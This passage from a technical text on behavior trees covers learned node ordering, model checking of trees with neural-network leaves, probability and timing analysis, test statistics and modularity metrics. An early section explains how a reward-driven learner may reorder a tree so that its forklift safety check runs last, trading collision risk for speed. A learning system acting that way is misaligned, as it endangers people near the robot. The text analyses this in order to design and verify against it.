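the dangerous states in which the task fails. If the task never fails there, this set is empty. The guard is still in the tree but never runs.

The warehouse robot's root sequence starts with a guard condition, *Safe from forklift?*. Li and colleagues also define a learning sequence, which can reorder its children. If such a node ticked the job before the guard, *Move to goal* would return Running and the sequence would stop there. It would not check for forklifts until the job was finished, so nothing would trigger Rietz and colleagues' emergency stop on the way.

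A learner may put the guard last because that order earns more reward. Suppose each stop for the forklift takes 50 ticks and loses 0.1 points per tick, while driving on causes a collision in 1% of encounters, with a penalty of 100 points. The learner then loses 5 points by stopping but only 1 on average by driving on, so the best order puts the guard last. A penalty above 500 would reverse this, but only if the learner experiences collisions. If it drives on in 100 encounters, it has a 37% chance of having none.

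Other ranking rules cause the same problem. Sorting by success rate ranks a recovery action that works 90% of the time below a task leaf that works 95% of the time, although the two do different jobs. The rule in *APC-RL* gives every policy some chance of running. If η = 1 and a guard has a value of 10 and a task a value of 8 in a dangerous state, the task runs on 12% of ticks there. At ten ticks a second, that is more than once a second.

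Dey and Child's designer had put retreat first to help the prey survive, but the sorting step can move it like any other branch. Seeking safety earned 15 points, the largest reward in their table, which favors retreat. A designer who later raised the reward for eating from 10 to 20 could move retreat down the order without meaning to. Dey and Child suggest that designers review the new order and adopt the parts they want, which gives them a chance to notice the change, but a node that reorders itself while the robot works does not.

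### What must stay fixed

If the warehouse robot has several boxes to deliver, it can learn which to take next while the rest of the tree keeps its order:

```
Sequence
├─ Safe from forklift?
└─ Fallback
   ├─ All items placed?
   ├─ Learned choice
   │  ├─ Deliver item A
   │  ├─ Deliver item B
   │  └─ Deliver item C
   └─ Call staff
```

The forklift check stays first and receives every tick, and the software discards the current choice whenever the check fails. The goal check must come before the deliveries so that the robot stops when it has finished. *Call staff* comes last because it never fails, so nothing after it would run.

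The order inside each delivery must also stay fixed. In the original warehouse tree, *Move to item* has no precondition and relies on the branches above it to take over once the robot has the item. If a learner moved it to first place, the robot would go looking for an item it was already carrying. An engineer should therefore let a learner reorder only children that include all their own preconditions. The deliveries meet this requirement if each one fails when its item has already been placed or is out of reach.

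With these nodes fixed, the guard protects the robot whatever order it learns, under the same conditions as any other task behind a guard. "Optimal" then means the best behavior the fixed nodes allow, which may earn less reward than the best behavior overall. A robot that has to stop for forklifts will be slower than one that drives past them, and training should not be able to remove that difference.

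A learned policy can also be worse than the best one the fixed nodes allow. Dietterich calls a hierarchy recursively optimal if each part does as well as it can given the parts below it, and hierarchically optimal if the whole does as well as its structure permits. In the MAXQ example, *Grasp* was trained to finish quickly, in 30 ticks, and the selector correctly chose to ask the staff, at −210 against −230. If grasping the box from its other side took 40 ticks but left only 140 for the rest of the job, it would be worth −180, better than either option the selector has. The selector can't find this grasp because it chooses among leaves and does not change how they work. MAXQ provides only recursive optimality. Giving *Grasp* a final reward based on the value of the state it leaves behind, as Kartašev and Ögren do for *Move To*, would lead it to learn the better grasp.

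A learned choice also changes the regions to which the convergence theorem applies. Each delivery's operating region contains the states in which the selector picks it, so a selector that keeps switching between A and B before finishing either can violate the theorem's premises even if both deliveries work perfectly. An engineer can check the regions once training has stopped. If the robot keeps learning after deployment, the regions keep changing, and the check applies only to the version the engineer examined.

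## Model checking trees with learned parts

Once training has stopped, an engineer can use software to check what a tree will do. A model checker takes a finite model of a system and explores every state the system can reach. It either proves that a property holds in every run or produces a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. Engineers often write these properties in linear temporal logic, where G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. For the warehouse robot,

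G(*Safe from forklift?* fails → no task leaf runs)

is a safety property, which a single bad tick would violate. By contrast,

F(item placed)

is a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, because the robot might still place the item later, so a counterexample has to go on forever. In a finite model, the checker can present one as a run that ends in a loop.

### One tick as one step

In *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues (2024) model the state at the start of a tick as the blackboard, which is the memory the nodes share, and the environment, such as the positions of the box and the forklift. They assume that every node returns its status immediately and that the environment changes only between ticks. If every variable has finitely many values, the tree and its environment form a finite state machine that a model checker can explore.

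A direct translation takes one step for each node the tick visits. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) introduced a tool that can compute the whole tick in one step by writing each node's status as a formula. In a sequence of A and B, for example, B is active exactly when the sequence is active and A returns Success. The state then doesn't have to record which node the tick has reached. A later *BehaVerify* paper (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two translations on trees of increasing size. The times below are for a property in computation tree logic, a related language that can also express that something remains possible.

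| Nodes | Possible states, one step per node | Time | Possible states, one step per tick | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 2¹²³ | 4.6 s | 2⁹ | 0.06 s |
| 263 | 2²²⁷ | 53 s | 2¹⁰ | 0.11 s |
| 2,055 | No result | Over 5 min | 2¹³ | 2.2 s |

Checking a linear temporal logic property of the largest tree took 154 seconds. In the 2024 paper, the tool checked a tree with 20,000 nodes in 32 seconds, but that system had only 19,996 reachable states. A robot and a forklift on a 12 × 12 grid have 144² = 20,736 combinations of positions, so the surroundings can easily matter more than the size of the tree.

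The engineer also has to state what the environment may do between ticks, usually as a list of possible changes. The checker tries all of them. In one example by Serbinowska and colleagues, a drone searches for a moving target among trees that block its view. If the target can move only every tenth turn, the drone always finds it. If the target can move every fifth turn and the drone's controller is unchanged, the checker finds a run in which the target stays hidden by circling a tree.

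### Faults in priorities and memory

Biggar and Zamani (2020), in *A Framework for Formal Verification of Behavior Trees With Linear Temporal Logic*, write both the tree and the property as temporal logic formulas, then check whether any run can satisfy the tree's formula and violate the property. Their framework supports only true-or-false variables, and Serbinowska and colleagues write that its examples seemed to take over an hour for very small trees. In one of these examples, a Mars rover should hibernate in a storm. Checks with BehaVerify and another recent tool both show that this property is false, because low power can preempt hibernation.

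Serbinowska and Johnson found similar conflicts in the tree of an underwater robot. They checked whether each of five warnings triggers its own surfacing task in the same tick. Only the low-battery warning did, probably because warnings with higher priority can override the others. A weaker property, that a warning triggers some surfacing task, held for every warning except the one for reaching home. With the fastest translation, checking each pair of properties took 0.6 to 3.6 seconds.

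Nodes with memory caused a fault in a drone's tree. The drone should land when its battery is critical. But if the battery first becomes low, a sequence with memory starts a navigation task and keeps resuming it, skipping the battery checks even after the charge becomes critical. Serbinowska and colleagues found this in their version of a tree from *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*. They could not copy the tree exactly because the two tools use different kinds of nodes, and the original tool timed out on a simpler property, so nobody has confirmed the fault in the original tree. BehaVerify took 87 seconds to prove that the drone stays within its height limits. When they rewrote the tree without memory nodes, the proof took half a second.

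### Deadlines and timed automata

BehaVerify counts ticks but cannot directly express how long a leaf takes. Matheu and colleagues translate trees into timed automata partly so that Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, can check deadlines. Each leaf is a formula such as "reach A within T". In one example, a robot must visit A, recharge if its battery is at 80% or less, and then visit B. Uppaal finds a run that goes straight from A to B when the battery starts full, and one that includes the charger when it starts at 75%. Matheu and colleagues do not report how long Uppaal took.

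A tree of sequences and fallbacks with N leaves needs only N + 2 states, not counting the automata for the leaves. A parallel node with ten children needs at most 32 states. However, its children run at the same time, so the checker also has to track combinations of their statuses, of which there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 if each child can be running, successful or failed.

Matheu and colleagues state a theorem that a tree and its automaton behave equivalently. This can hold only for sequences with memory, because their automaton never returns to a finished child. In an ordinary sequence of *Safe from forklift?* and a task, suppose the check returns Success and the task returns Running at the first tick. At the second tick, the check returns Success again, but the automaton has already moved on to the task, so this Success would be recorded as the task finishing. An engineer who wants to verify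 a guard therefore needs a translation that rechecks it at every tick.

### Three ways to model a learned leaf

The least demanding option is to let a learned leaf do anything. Serbinowska and Johnson's general translation does this for statuses by letting any custom leaf return Success, Failure or Running. The later version of the tool can also leave actions open. In one example, a drone moves in an arbitrary direction at every tick. It can always still reach its goal, but it is not guaranteed to, because it could fly north and south forever. If the checker proves that every run with such a leaf satisfies a property, the property remains true after any amount of retraining. The drone's ability to reach its goal is not protected in this way, because it requires only that some run leads there, and a retrained policy that always flies north could make it false.

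A guard works only if the task cannot move the robot too far in one tick. The engineer should therefore let the policy give any command but restrict the command's physical effect, for example by limiting the robot's speed.

A contract is a stronger assumption about what the leaf achieves. The difference matters when checking F(item placed). Suppose an engineer reduces the warehouse job to five stages: the robot is far from the item, near it, holding it, holding it at the goal, or finished. Assume for now that the forklift stays away and that the other three leaves each complete their stage within 200 ticks without undoing progress. The result of the check then depends on *Move to goal*.

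| Assumption about *Move to goal* | F(item placed) | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| None | False | It drops the box, *Grasp* picks it up, and this repeats forever |
| It never drops the box | False | It stands still with the box forever |
| Within 200 ticks, it reaches the goal or drops the box | False | It drops the box every time |
| Within 200 ticks, it reaches the goal without dropping the box | True | None |

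Under the full contract, the robot places the item within 4 × 200 = 800 ticks, or 80 seconds. The model has only 801 states, one for each tick of each unfinished stage and one for the finished job. The contract requires a leaf to preserve earlier progress and finish in bounded time. These are the two main premises of the convergence theorem, and the counterexamples show why neither is enough alone. The safety property from the start of this section holds in all four rows because it depends only on the position of the forklift check.

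If the forklift can approach, F(item placed) becomes false again even under the full contract, because the forklift might never leave. The property holds if the forklift keeps leaving for at least 200 ticks at a time and the robot keeps its box and its place during emergency stops. Assuming only that the forklift always leaves eventually is too weak, because it could come back every 100 ticks and no leaf would ever get 200 ticks in a row.

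The model checker assumes the contract holds, so the engineer needs other evidence for it, such as test runs. The software can also check for violations while the robot runs. *On Behavior Trees and their Verification* describes monitors that check a temporal logic property at runtime and let the tree respond when the system violates it. This helps when the robot drops a box, which it can pick up again, but not when it collides with something.

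### Putting the network in the model

The most demanding option is to include the trained network itself in the model. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) do this for a drone on a grid with obstacles in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*. The network receives the positions of the drone and its target and chooses one of four directions or no movement. They checked that the drone never enters an obstacle and that it eventually reaches every target that is not inside an obstacle.

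The network can be translated for the model checker in two ways. In the first, the model checker calculates the network's output using rounded weights and a fixed number of bits. The second runs the network beforehand on every possible input and stores the results in a table. For a network with 300 neurons on a small grid, checking the obstacle property took about 153 seconds with the calculation and 0.07 seconds with the table. Because of the rounding, a proof that uses the calculation applies to a slightly different network, which might choose another direction when two scores are almost equal. The table contains the network's actual choices, and its checking time does not depend on the number of neurons.

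The larger grid had 6.25 million combinations of drone and target positions. The checker proved in 29 seconds that the drone never enters an obstacle. Serbinowska and colleagues also checked whether the drone always reaches its target, but they stopped that check after an hour without a result.

Reaching the target was also the harder property for an imperfect network to satisfy. On a 10 × 10 grid, Serbinowska and colleagues compared a network with 100% accuracy on its training data with one at 99.95%. Both passed the obstacle check in under a second. The checker also proved that the first network always reaches its targets, but for the second it found a run in which the drone stops and never arrives. If the training data contained each of the 10,000 possible inputs once, the second network made only five mistakes. But if it wrongly chooses not to move, the drone's position stays the same,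 so the network receives the same input and repeats the mistake at every later tick. Errors that were independent from tick to tick would at worst delay the drone. A test of individual decisions would have shown almost no difference between the networks.

### Five networks for avoiding collisions

The 2025 paper also applies the table method to part of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The full system has 45 networks. Serbinowska and colleagues keep the two aircraft at the same altitude, which leaves five networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. The tree chooses a network based on the previous advice. Each network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and advises either no turn or a weak or strong turn left or right.

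One model covers a small range of inputs. The properties have the form "if the previous advice was a strong left turn, the next is a weak left turn". Five were true and a sixth was false.

| Inputs per network | Translation | Building the model | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,524 | 1.6 s | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| 109,989 | 9.2 s | 20.6 s | 12.2 s |
| 456,775 | 38.3 s | 115.3 s | Stopped after 10 min |

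The paper gives the smallest distance range as 9,975 to 100,025 feet, which would produce about 29 million inputs. The total of 16,524 inputs fits a range of 99,975 to 100,025 feet, which is only 50 feet wide. An aircraft flying at 500 feet per second toward the other's path would leave that range in about a tenth of a second. The proof therefore covers single pieces of advice in a narrow situation, not a whole encounter.

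A second model tracks the aircraft as they move and checks that they stay at least 200 feet apart. Building it took 40 seconds and checking it took 9. But it rounds positions heavily, lets aircraft change direction instantly, and updates only every six seconds. Suppose two aircraft are 3,600 feet apart and fly straight at each other at 500 and 700 feet per second. They would collide after three seconds, but the model would not update until six seconds had passed, when they would be 3,600 feet apart again. Serbinowska and colleagues call this model a proof of concept and say it cannot show that the real system is correct.

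### Cameras and incomplete models

A table is impractical for a policy that uses camera images. Even a black-and-white image of 8 × 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible values. Translating the largest aircraft model, which needed about 2.3 million network outputs, took 38 seconds. At that rate, a table for the 8 × 8 image would take about ten million years. BehaVerify can also describe a network's layers symbolically, but the 2026 experiments all use tables. A faster method would still need a model of which images the camera can produce in each situation, and an engineer can hardly specify every pattern of glare and dirt.

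Serbinowska and colleagues suggest a compromise in the 2025 paper. A specialized verifier would prove that the network satisfies a contract, and the model checker would use only the contract. They leave this as future work, and the approach would still require a description of the possible images.

An engineer can instead leave out the images and model the detector's mistakes. The true gap to the forklift and the result of *Safe from forklift?* become separate variables that can disagree. If they can disagree at every tick, the checker will find a collision. If the engineer assumes at most two misses in a row, the guard has to trigger two ticks earlier. The robot and forklift approach each other by 0.4 m per tick, so the required gap grows from 3.4 to 4.2 m. The checker can confirm that 4.2 m is enough under this assumption, but not that the detector never misses three times in a row.

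### Why no algorithm can check every tree

Better software will not remove every limit on verification. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, studied controllers that choose each action with a decision tree, a series of tests such as "x ≤ 3". They proved that if the system has unlimited time to reach its goal, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will get there while avoiding errors. This holds even for the simplest dynamics they consider, in which the change in the state depends only on the chosen action.

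The proof uses a two-counter machine, a primitive computer whose program can increase, decrease and test two whole numbers. Two state variables hold the numbers, and a third holds the position in the program. At each step, the decision tree maps the current instruction to the action that carries it out. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. The construction has no error states, but if the stopping state is labelled as dangerous instead of as the goal, no algorithm can decide whether every such system is safe either.

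The result also applies to behavior trees, because they can do whatever a decision tree does. "If p, do A; otherwise do B" becomes a fallback whose first child is the sequence p → A and whose second child is B, as long as A never returns Failure. Similarly, Serbinowska and colleagues prove that a behavior tree whose memory can store unlimited whole numbers can carry out any computation.

Both proofs rely on numbers without an upper limit. If all variables have finitely many values, a checker can in principle explore every state, which is why BehaVerify can give definite answers. Confining a robot to a small room is not enough by itself, because with other dynamics a counter with value c could be stored as a distance of 2⁻ᶜ meters, which halves every time the counter goes up by one. No sensor or computer has the unlimited precision this would require, but a mathematical model with exact real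 numbers allows it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out checking a particular tree. Schilling and colleagues trained a five-node decision tree to imitate a neural network, then proved that the tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. Their method calculates whole sets of reachable states, including those between control steps, and stops when no new states appear. An engineer could replace a learned leaf with such a decision tree, but the proof wouldn't cover the original network.

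Setting a deadline also makes the problem decidable for the simple dynamics in the theorem, although solving it can still take a lot of computation. "The robot places the item within 800 ticks" is therefore easier to check in principle than "the robot eventually places the item", and more useful to someone waiting for the box.

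## Success probabilities and completion times

A counterexample from a model checker proves that a robot can drop its box. An engineer also wants to know how often the robot will drop it and how long a delivery takes. The engineer can estimate both from the reliability and speed of the tree's leaves.

Suppose first that the tree tries each leaf at most once, that leaf i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and that the outcomes are independent. A sequence needs every leaf to succeed, which happens with probability

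p₁p₂…pₙ.

If each leaf succeeds 95% of the time, a sequence of four leaves succeeds about 81% of the time, and a sequence of twenty succeeds 36% of the time. For a ten-leaf sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each leaf must succeed about 99.9% of the time. A fallback fails only if every leaf fails, so a fallback with two leaves that each succeed with probability 0.8 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The engineer can work up the tree this way, treating each subtree as a single leaf once its probability is known. For example, a grasp that succeeds 80% of the time, followed by three leaves that each succeed 95% of the time, gives a sequence that succeeds 69% of the time. Adding a second grasping method with the same 80% success rate as a fallback for the first raises this to 82%.

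### Adding time

Colledanchise, Marzinotto and Ögren (2014), in *Performance Analysis of Stochastic Behavior Trees*, describe each action leaf by its success probability p and two rates, μ and ν. The time the leaf takes is random, with mean 1/μ when it succeeds and 1/ν when it fails, so its mean duration is

T = p/μ + (1 − p)/ν.

They assume that both times have exponential distributions, which means that a leaf's chance of finishing in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has been running. They also assume that once a leaf has returned Success or Failure, it keeps returning the same status until its parent has finished, and that conditions don't change during that time.

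Under these assumptions, a node and its children form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. The chain for a sequence of *Grasp* and *Place* starts with *Grasp* running. If *Grasp* fails, the chain moves to a failure state. Otherwise it moves to "*Place* running", and from there to success or a second failure state. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

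| | Success probability | Mean time to succeed | Mean time to fail | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grasp* | 0.90 | 10 s | 30 s | 12 s |
| *Place* | 0.80 | 5 s | 10 s | 6 s |
| Sequence | 0.72 | 15 s | 23.6 s | 17.4 s |

The sequence succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 and then takes 10 + 5 seconds. It can fail at *Grasp*, with probability 0.1 and after 30 seconds, or at *Place*, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and after 10 + 10 seconds. The mean time to fail is therefore

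(0.1 × 30 + 0.18 × 20)/0.28 ≈ 23.6 s.

The mean duration is 12 + 0.9 × 6 = 17.4 seconds, because *Place* runs in only 90% of cases.

The chain also gives the probability of success by time t, which here is 0.72(1 − e^(−t/12))², or 61% after 30 seconds. The assumed distributions give 65%. The chain's estimate is too low because it uses *Grasp*'s overall mean of 12 seconds, although successful grasps average only 10. One level up the tree, the method treats the sequence's time to succeed as exponential with a mean of 15 seconds. This puts 12% of successes in the first two seconds, compared with only 3% when the two leaves' times are added. The means are correct in both cases, so they are more reliable than the predicted chance of meeting a deadline.

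In the 2014 paper's main example, a robot searches the floor, the drawers and the closet for an object, then tries to grasp it with one hand and, if that fails, with two. The formulas give a success probability of 49%, with a mean time of 169 seconds for successes and 223 for failures. About 80,000 simulated runs agreed with the calculated rates to within 0.2%. The printed errors are 100 times smaller, apparently because they were not converted to percentages. Three of the printed inputs must also be wrong. The success and failure rates for searching the floor are swapped, and the one-hand grasp should have a failure rate of 2 per second, not 20. With these corrections, the formulas reproduce all six published rates. The simulation drew its outcomes from the assumed distributions, so it tests the algebra but not whether real grasps follow those distributions.

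Searching the drawers before the floor raises the chance of having the object within 100 seconds from about 20% to 30%, although the eventual success rate stays the same. To minimize the mean duration of a fallback, the engineer should put A before B if

T_A/p_A < T_B/p_B.

With the corrected inputs, this ratio is 293 seconds for the floor and 125 for the drawers. Starting with the drawers shortens the average search from 184 to 143 seconds. *Behavior-Tree-Based Person Search for Symbiotic Autonomous Mobile Robot Tasks* (2021) uses the same kind of analysis for a mobile robot that looks for people.

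### When outcomes depend on each other

For a sequence, p₂ has to be the second leaf's success rate after the first leaf has succeeded, which may differ from its rate when tested separately. Suppose *Grasp* gets a firm hold in 70% of runs and a poor one in 20%, and fails in the rest. *Place* succeeds 95% of the time after a firm hold but only 50% after a poor one. An engineer who tested *Place* only with firm holds would predict that the sequence succeeds in 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of runs. It actually succeeds in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 77%.

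The engineer can fix this by splitting "*Grasp* succeeded" into two states of the chain, or by measuring *Place* inside the tree, where it succeeds 85% of the time. But that 85% holds only for this version of *Grasp*. As Kartašev and Ögren's box-pushing task showed, retraining one leaf can change how well the next one works, and a new environment can change all the measured rates.

Retries cause a different problem, because the 2014 analysis assumes that a leaf's result is final, while a reactive tree can return to an earlier leaf when a condition changes. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 10 seconds to grasp a box and 20 to carry it, and drops it at the end of 20% of trips. With only one attempt per box, it delivers 80% of them. If it can pick up a dropped box and the drops are independent, it eventually delivers every box, in 30/0.8 = 37.5 seconds on average. But if the same 20% of boxes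 are always too heavy for the suction cup, those boxes never arrive. Single attempts give an 80% success rate in both cases, so the engineer has to test repeated attempts with the same box to tell them apart.

Whether attempts are independent matters most for weak policies. *From Dialogue to Execution* allows three attempts, which would raise the strawberry policy's success rate from 30% to 66% if they were independent. If the policy always fails with the same strawberries, the rate stays at 30%.

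Fallbacks have the same weakness, because their benefit comes from one leaf succeeding where another fails. Let two leaves each fail with probability f, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Both fail with probability

f² + ρf(1 − f),

so the fallback's success rate exceeds that of a single leaf by

f(1 − f)(1 − ρ).

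The correlation is therefore exactly the share of the benefit that the fallback loses.

Suppose two grasping policies each succeed on 80% of boxes. Both always fail on boxes wrapped in clear film, which make up 15% of the total, and their failures on other boxes are independent. Each must then succeed on about 94% of the other boxes. A fallback that tries the second policy when the first fails succeeds 84.7% of the time, compared with 96% if all failures were independent. The second policy succeeds on only 24% of the boxes on which the first has failed. Adding more policies that always fail on film-wrapped boxes could never raise the success rate above 85%, while three fully independent policies, each with an 80% success rate, would reach 99.2%.

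Sequences are much less sensitive to correlation than fallbacks. If four leaves each fail in 5% of runs, the sequence succeeds in 80% of runs if the failures never coincide and in 95% if they always do. Assuming independence gives 81%, which is close to the lower limit. For the two-leaf fallback, assuming independence gives 96%, far above the 80% success rate if both leaves always fail together. Assuming independence without evidence is therefore riskier for fallbacks.

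### Models that include the situation

*Planning under Uncertainty from Behaviour Trees* (2025) lets an action's outcome depend on the state. The method extracts a set of states from an existing tree. It then learns Bayesian networks, which describe how each action's outcome depends on other variables, and combines them into a Markov decision process. Solving this process gives a new policy for when to run the tree's actions. For example, if a route is often blocked near its end, the robot may do better by choosing another route at the start. The method shortened completion times in navigation and search tasks.

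Other researchers generate the tree itself. In *Behavior Tree Learning for Robotic Task Planning through Monte Carlo DAG Search*, Scheide, Best and Hollinger (2021) define a grammar of possible trees and search it for good ones. One of their tests was a simulated search at sea. Their *Synthesizing Compact Behavior Trees for Probabilistic Robotics Domains* (2025) starts instead from a list of actions and the probabilities of their effects. The algorithm calculates the best policy for this description, simplifies the policy's rules with Boolean algebra and converts them into a tree.

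Such a tree is optimal only for the probabilities in the description. In the 2014 search example, starting with the drawers is better than starting with the floor as long as the drawer search succeeds at least 34% of the time. If the drawer search succeeded less often in a new environment, a different order would be better, even if every leaf still worked.

An engineer can also simulate a tree that is too complicated for formulas. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) translates a robot's tree, its other software and its environment into one model. The tool reads the same tree file that the robot uses, but the engineer has to model how the leaves behave. A statistical model checker then simulates runs until there is enough evidence about a property. In a robotic manipulation system, the check identified problems in less than a second, and checking time grew only linearly with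 model size.

The number of runs needed depends on the precision the engineer wants. By a standard bound, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, however large the model is. An accident that happens on average once in 100,000 runs has only a 17% chance of appearing in those 18,400 runs. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases.

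### Estimating the leaves' rates

All these calculations need numbers for the leaves. *Hidden Markov Models derived from Behavior Trees* (2019) estimates a leaf's success probability by dividing the number of times it returned Success by the number of times it ran. If the counts come from runs of the whole tree, they reflect the states in which the leaf actually starts. For example, the counts for the second leaf of a fallback include only cases in which the first has failed. Iovino and colleagues describe how hidden Markov models can help estimate these probabilities when only noisy observations of a run are available. If a learned detector supplies the statuses, its false Successes inflate the estimate.

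A policy that freezes never returns Failure, so it has no mean time to fail until the engineer adds a time limit. The limit also turns slow successes into failures. For example, if successful grasps take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 seconds, a 30-second limit cuts off about 5% of them. Leaving out runs that a guard interrupts makes the leaf look faster than it is, because long runs are more likely to be interrupted. If durations are exponential, the engineer can correct this by dividing the total running time, including interrupted runs, by the number of completed runs.

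Success rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. A leaf that succeeds in 19 of 20 trials has an estimated success rate of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 75%. A sequence of four such leaves would succeed 81% of the time if each leaf's true rate were 95%, but only 32% of the time if it were 75%.

A record without failures also has a limit. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, which is roughly

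f = 3/n.

For the 1,000 warehouse episodes without a dropped box, this gives the limit of 0.3% mentioned earlier. A fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day could still drop 30 boxes a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the engineer would need about 300,000 episodes without a failure.

Testing the whole tree is more informative than testing its leaves separately. Suppose a tree runs four leaves in sequence, and each leaf succeeds in all 1,000 of its trials. A simple method for bounding all four failure rates at once with 95% confidence gives an upper limit of 0.44% for each leaf, or about 1.7% for the sequence. If the complete sequence is tested instead and succeeds in all 1,000 runs, the limit falls to 0.3%, and those runs also test the handovers between leaves.

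The episodes have to be independent and resemble the robot's future work. If 1,000 episodes use only ten warehouse layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the robot fails, they provide as much evidence as ten episodes, and the limit is then 26%.

Choosing a policy by its test record also weakens the evidence. Suppose an engineer saves 20 versions of a policy during training and tests each on its own 1,000 episodes. If every version fails 0.3% of the time, each has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and there is a 64% chance that at least one version will show none. The engineer should therefore test the chosen version again on new episodes, and restart the episode count whenever the policy is retrained.

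## Modularity, readability and auditing

Engineers often recommend behavior trees because they are modular, readable and easy to audit, but these are separate properties. A controller is modular if an engineer can change one part without editing the others. It is readable if a person can predict which leaf will run in a given situation. It is auditable if an outsider can use evidence to check claims about the robot's behavior, such as that it drops fewer than one box in 10,000. A tree can be modular and readable but not auditable if nobody has evidence about what its leaves do.

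### A formal measure of modularity

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, define modularity exactly. They redraw a tree as a decision graph with one node for each leaf. An arrow labelled Success or Failure leads from a leaf to the one the tree would tick next if that leaf returned that status. The leaf in control is the one whose status has no matching arrow.

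A module is a group of leaves that the rest of the graph can treat as a single leaf. All arrows into the group must lead to the same first leaf. If a Failure arrow leaves the group, every leaf in the group must have a Failure arrow that leads either to the same place or to another leaf in the group. The same applies to Success arrows.

In the warehouse tree, *Near item?* and *Grasp* form a sequence. If either returns Failure, the tree ticks *Move to item* next. The pair is therefore a module, and an engineer could replace it with one leaf. In a hand-wired graph without an arrow from *Grasp* to *Move to item*, the pair would not be a module, because the effect of a Failure would depend on which leaf returned it.

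For a graph with a arrows, n nodes and s sinks (nodes without outgoing arrows), the cyclomatic complexity is

a + s − n + 1.

Cyclomatic complexity is 1 for a simple chain and grows with branching. Biggar and colleagues find the essential complexity by breaking the graph into nested modules, shrinking each module to a single node, and taking the highest cyclomatic complexity of any piece. The three warehouse leaves have three arrows and one sink, so their cyclomatic complexity is 2. Shrinking the module leaves only chains, so their essential complexity is 1. Removing the third arrow leaves two arrows, two sinks and no module to shrink, so the essential complexity is then 2.

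Biggar and colleagues prove that a decision graph has an essential complexity of 1, the lowest possible, exactly when it corresponds to a behavior tree or to a generalized tree with a different number of statuses. By this measure, trees are optimally modular, but so is a simpler design, the plain prioritized list of rules. The result covers sequences and fallbacks without memory, but not parallel nodes.

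The definition does not depend on what the leaves do. A tree scores 1 even if every leaf is a network with random weights, and retraining a leaf cannot change the score, though it can greatly change the robot's behavior. In Kartašev and Ögren's box-pushing task, retraining only *Move To* raised the success rate with the hand-written *Push* from about 40% to 97% without changing the diagram.

Biggar and colleagues also give a condition under which replacing a leaf is harmless. The new leaf must return Success and Failure in the same states as the old one and guarantee everything the old one did. Anything proved about the tree from those guarantees then remains true. The same condition applies to whole subtrees. An engineer who retrains a policy can meet the first requirement by keeping the old status tests, but the second requires evidence about the new policy. If the old *Move to goal* never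 dropped the box and a faster replacement drops it on 2% of trips, the replacement does not meet the condition, even though it fits into the same place in the tree.

### Comparisons with state machines

Finite state machines, which consist of states and explicit transitions between them, are still the usual choice in industry. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) tests both designs on the same simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, with the same code for the robot's skills. The robot first had to fetch one cube, then also recharge and dock, and later complete a larger task with five cubes. A state machine designed to recover from failures produced much the same behavior as the tree, both in simulation and on a real robot, so the differences were in the diagrams.

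In the journal version of the paper, Iovino and colleagues define readability as how easily a human operator can understand and debug the robot's behavior from the layout. They measure it by counting the elements in each diagram, without participants.

| Task | Tree: nodes and lines | State machine: states and arrows |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 27 | 24 |
| One cube, with recharging | 35 | 32 |
| One cube, with recharging and docking | 41 | 38 |
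| Five cubes, with docking | 153 | 114 |
| Five cubes, with docking and recharging | 159 | 140 |

The tree has more elements in every row, but it does better on a second count, of "active elements" that an engineer can manipulate, with 80 against the state machine's 140 in the last row. This count includes the state machine's arrows but not the tree's lines. That is reasonable for measuring editing work, since an engineer has to define each arrow separately, but a reader has to follow the lines in both diagrams.

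The behavior tree's clearest advantage over the state machine is that it is easier to change. Adding recharging to the one-cube task took 8 edits in either design. In the five-cube task, it took 6 edits to the tree and 26 to the state machine, because every existing state needed a new transition to the recharging state.

By Iovino and colleagues' formulas, a task with M actions needs about 7M − 1 elements as a tree and

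5M + 4 + k(M − 1)

as a state machine, where k is the number of actions that can interrupt all the others. With one such action, the state machine has fewer elements whenever M is above 4. With two, it always has three more than the tree, and with three the gap grows with the size of the task. The tree's advantage on this measure therefore depends mainly on how many interrupting actions the robot has.

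Iovino and colleagues also report a cyclomatic complexity of 1 for every tree and between 14 and 92 for the state machines. But 1 is the trees' essential complexity, which is a different measure. The decision graph of the one-cube tree has eight leaves, ten arrows and one sink, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4. The matching state machine has a cyclomatic complexity of 14, or 9 without the five arrows that only keep a state running, which decision graphs omit. The tree is still simpler, but the difference is much smaller than in the published figures.

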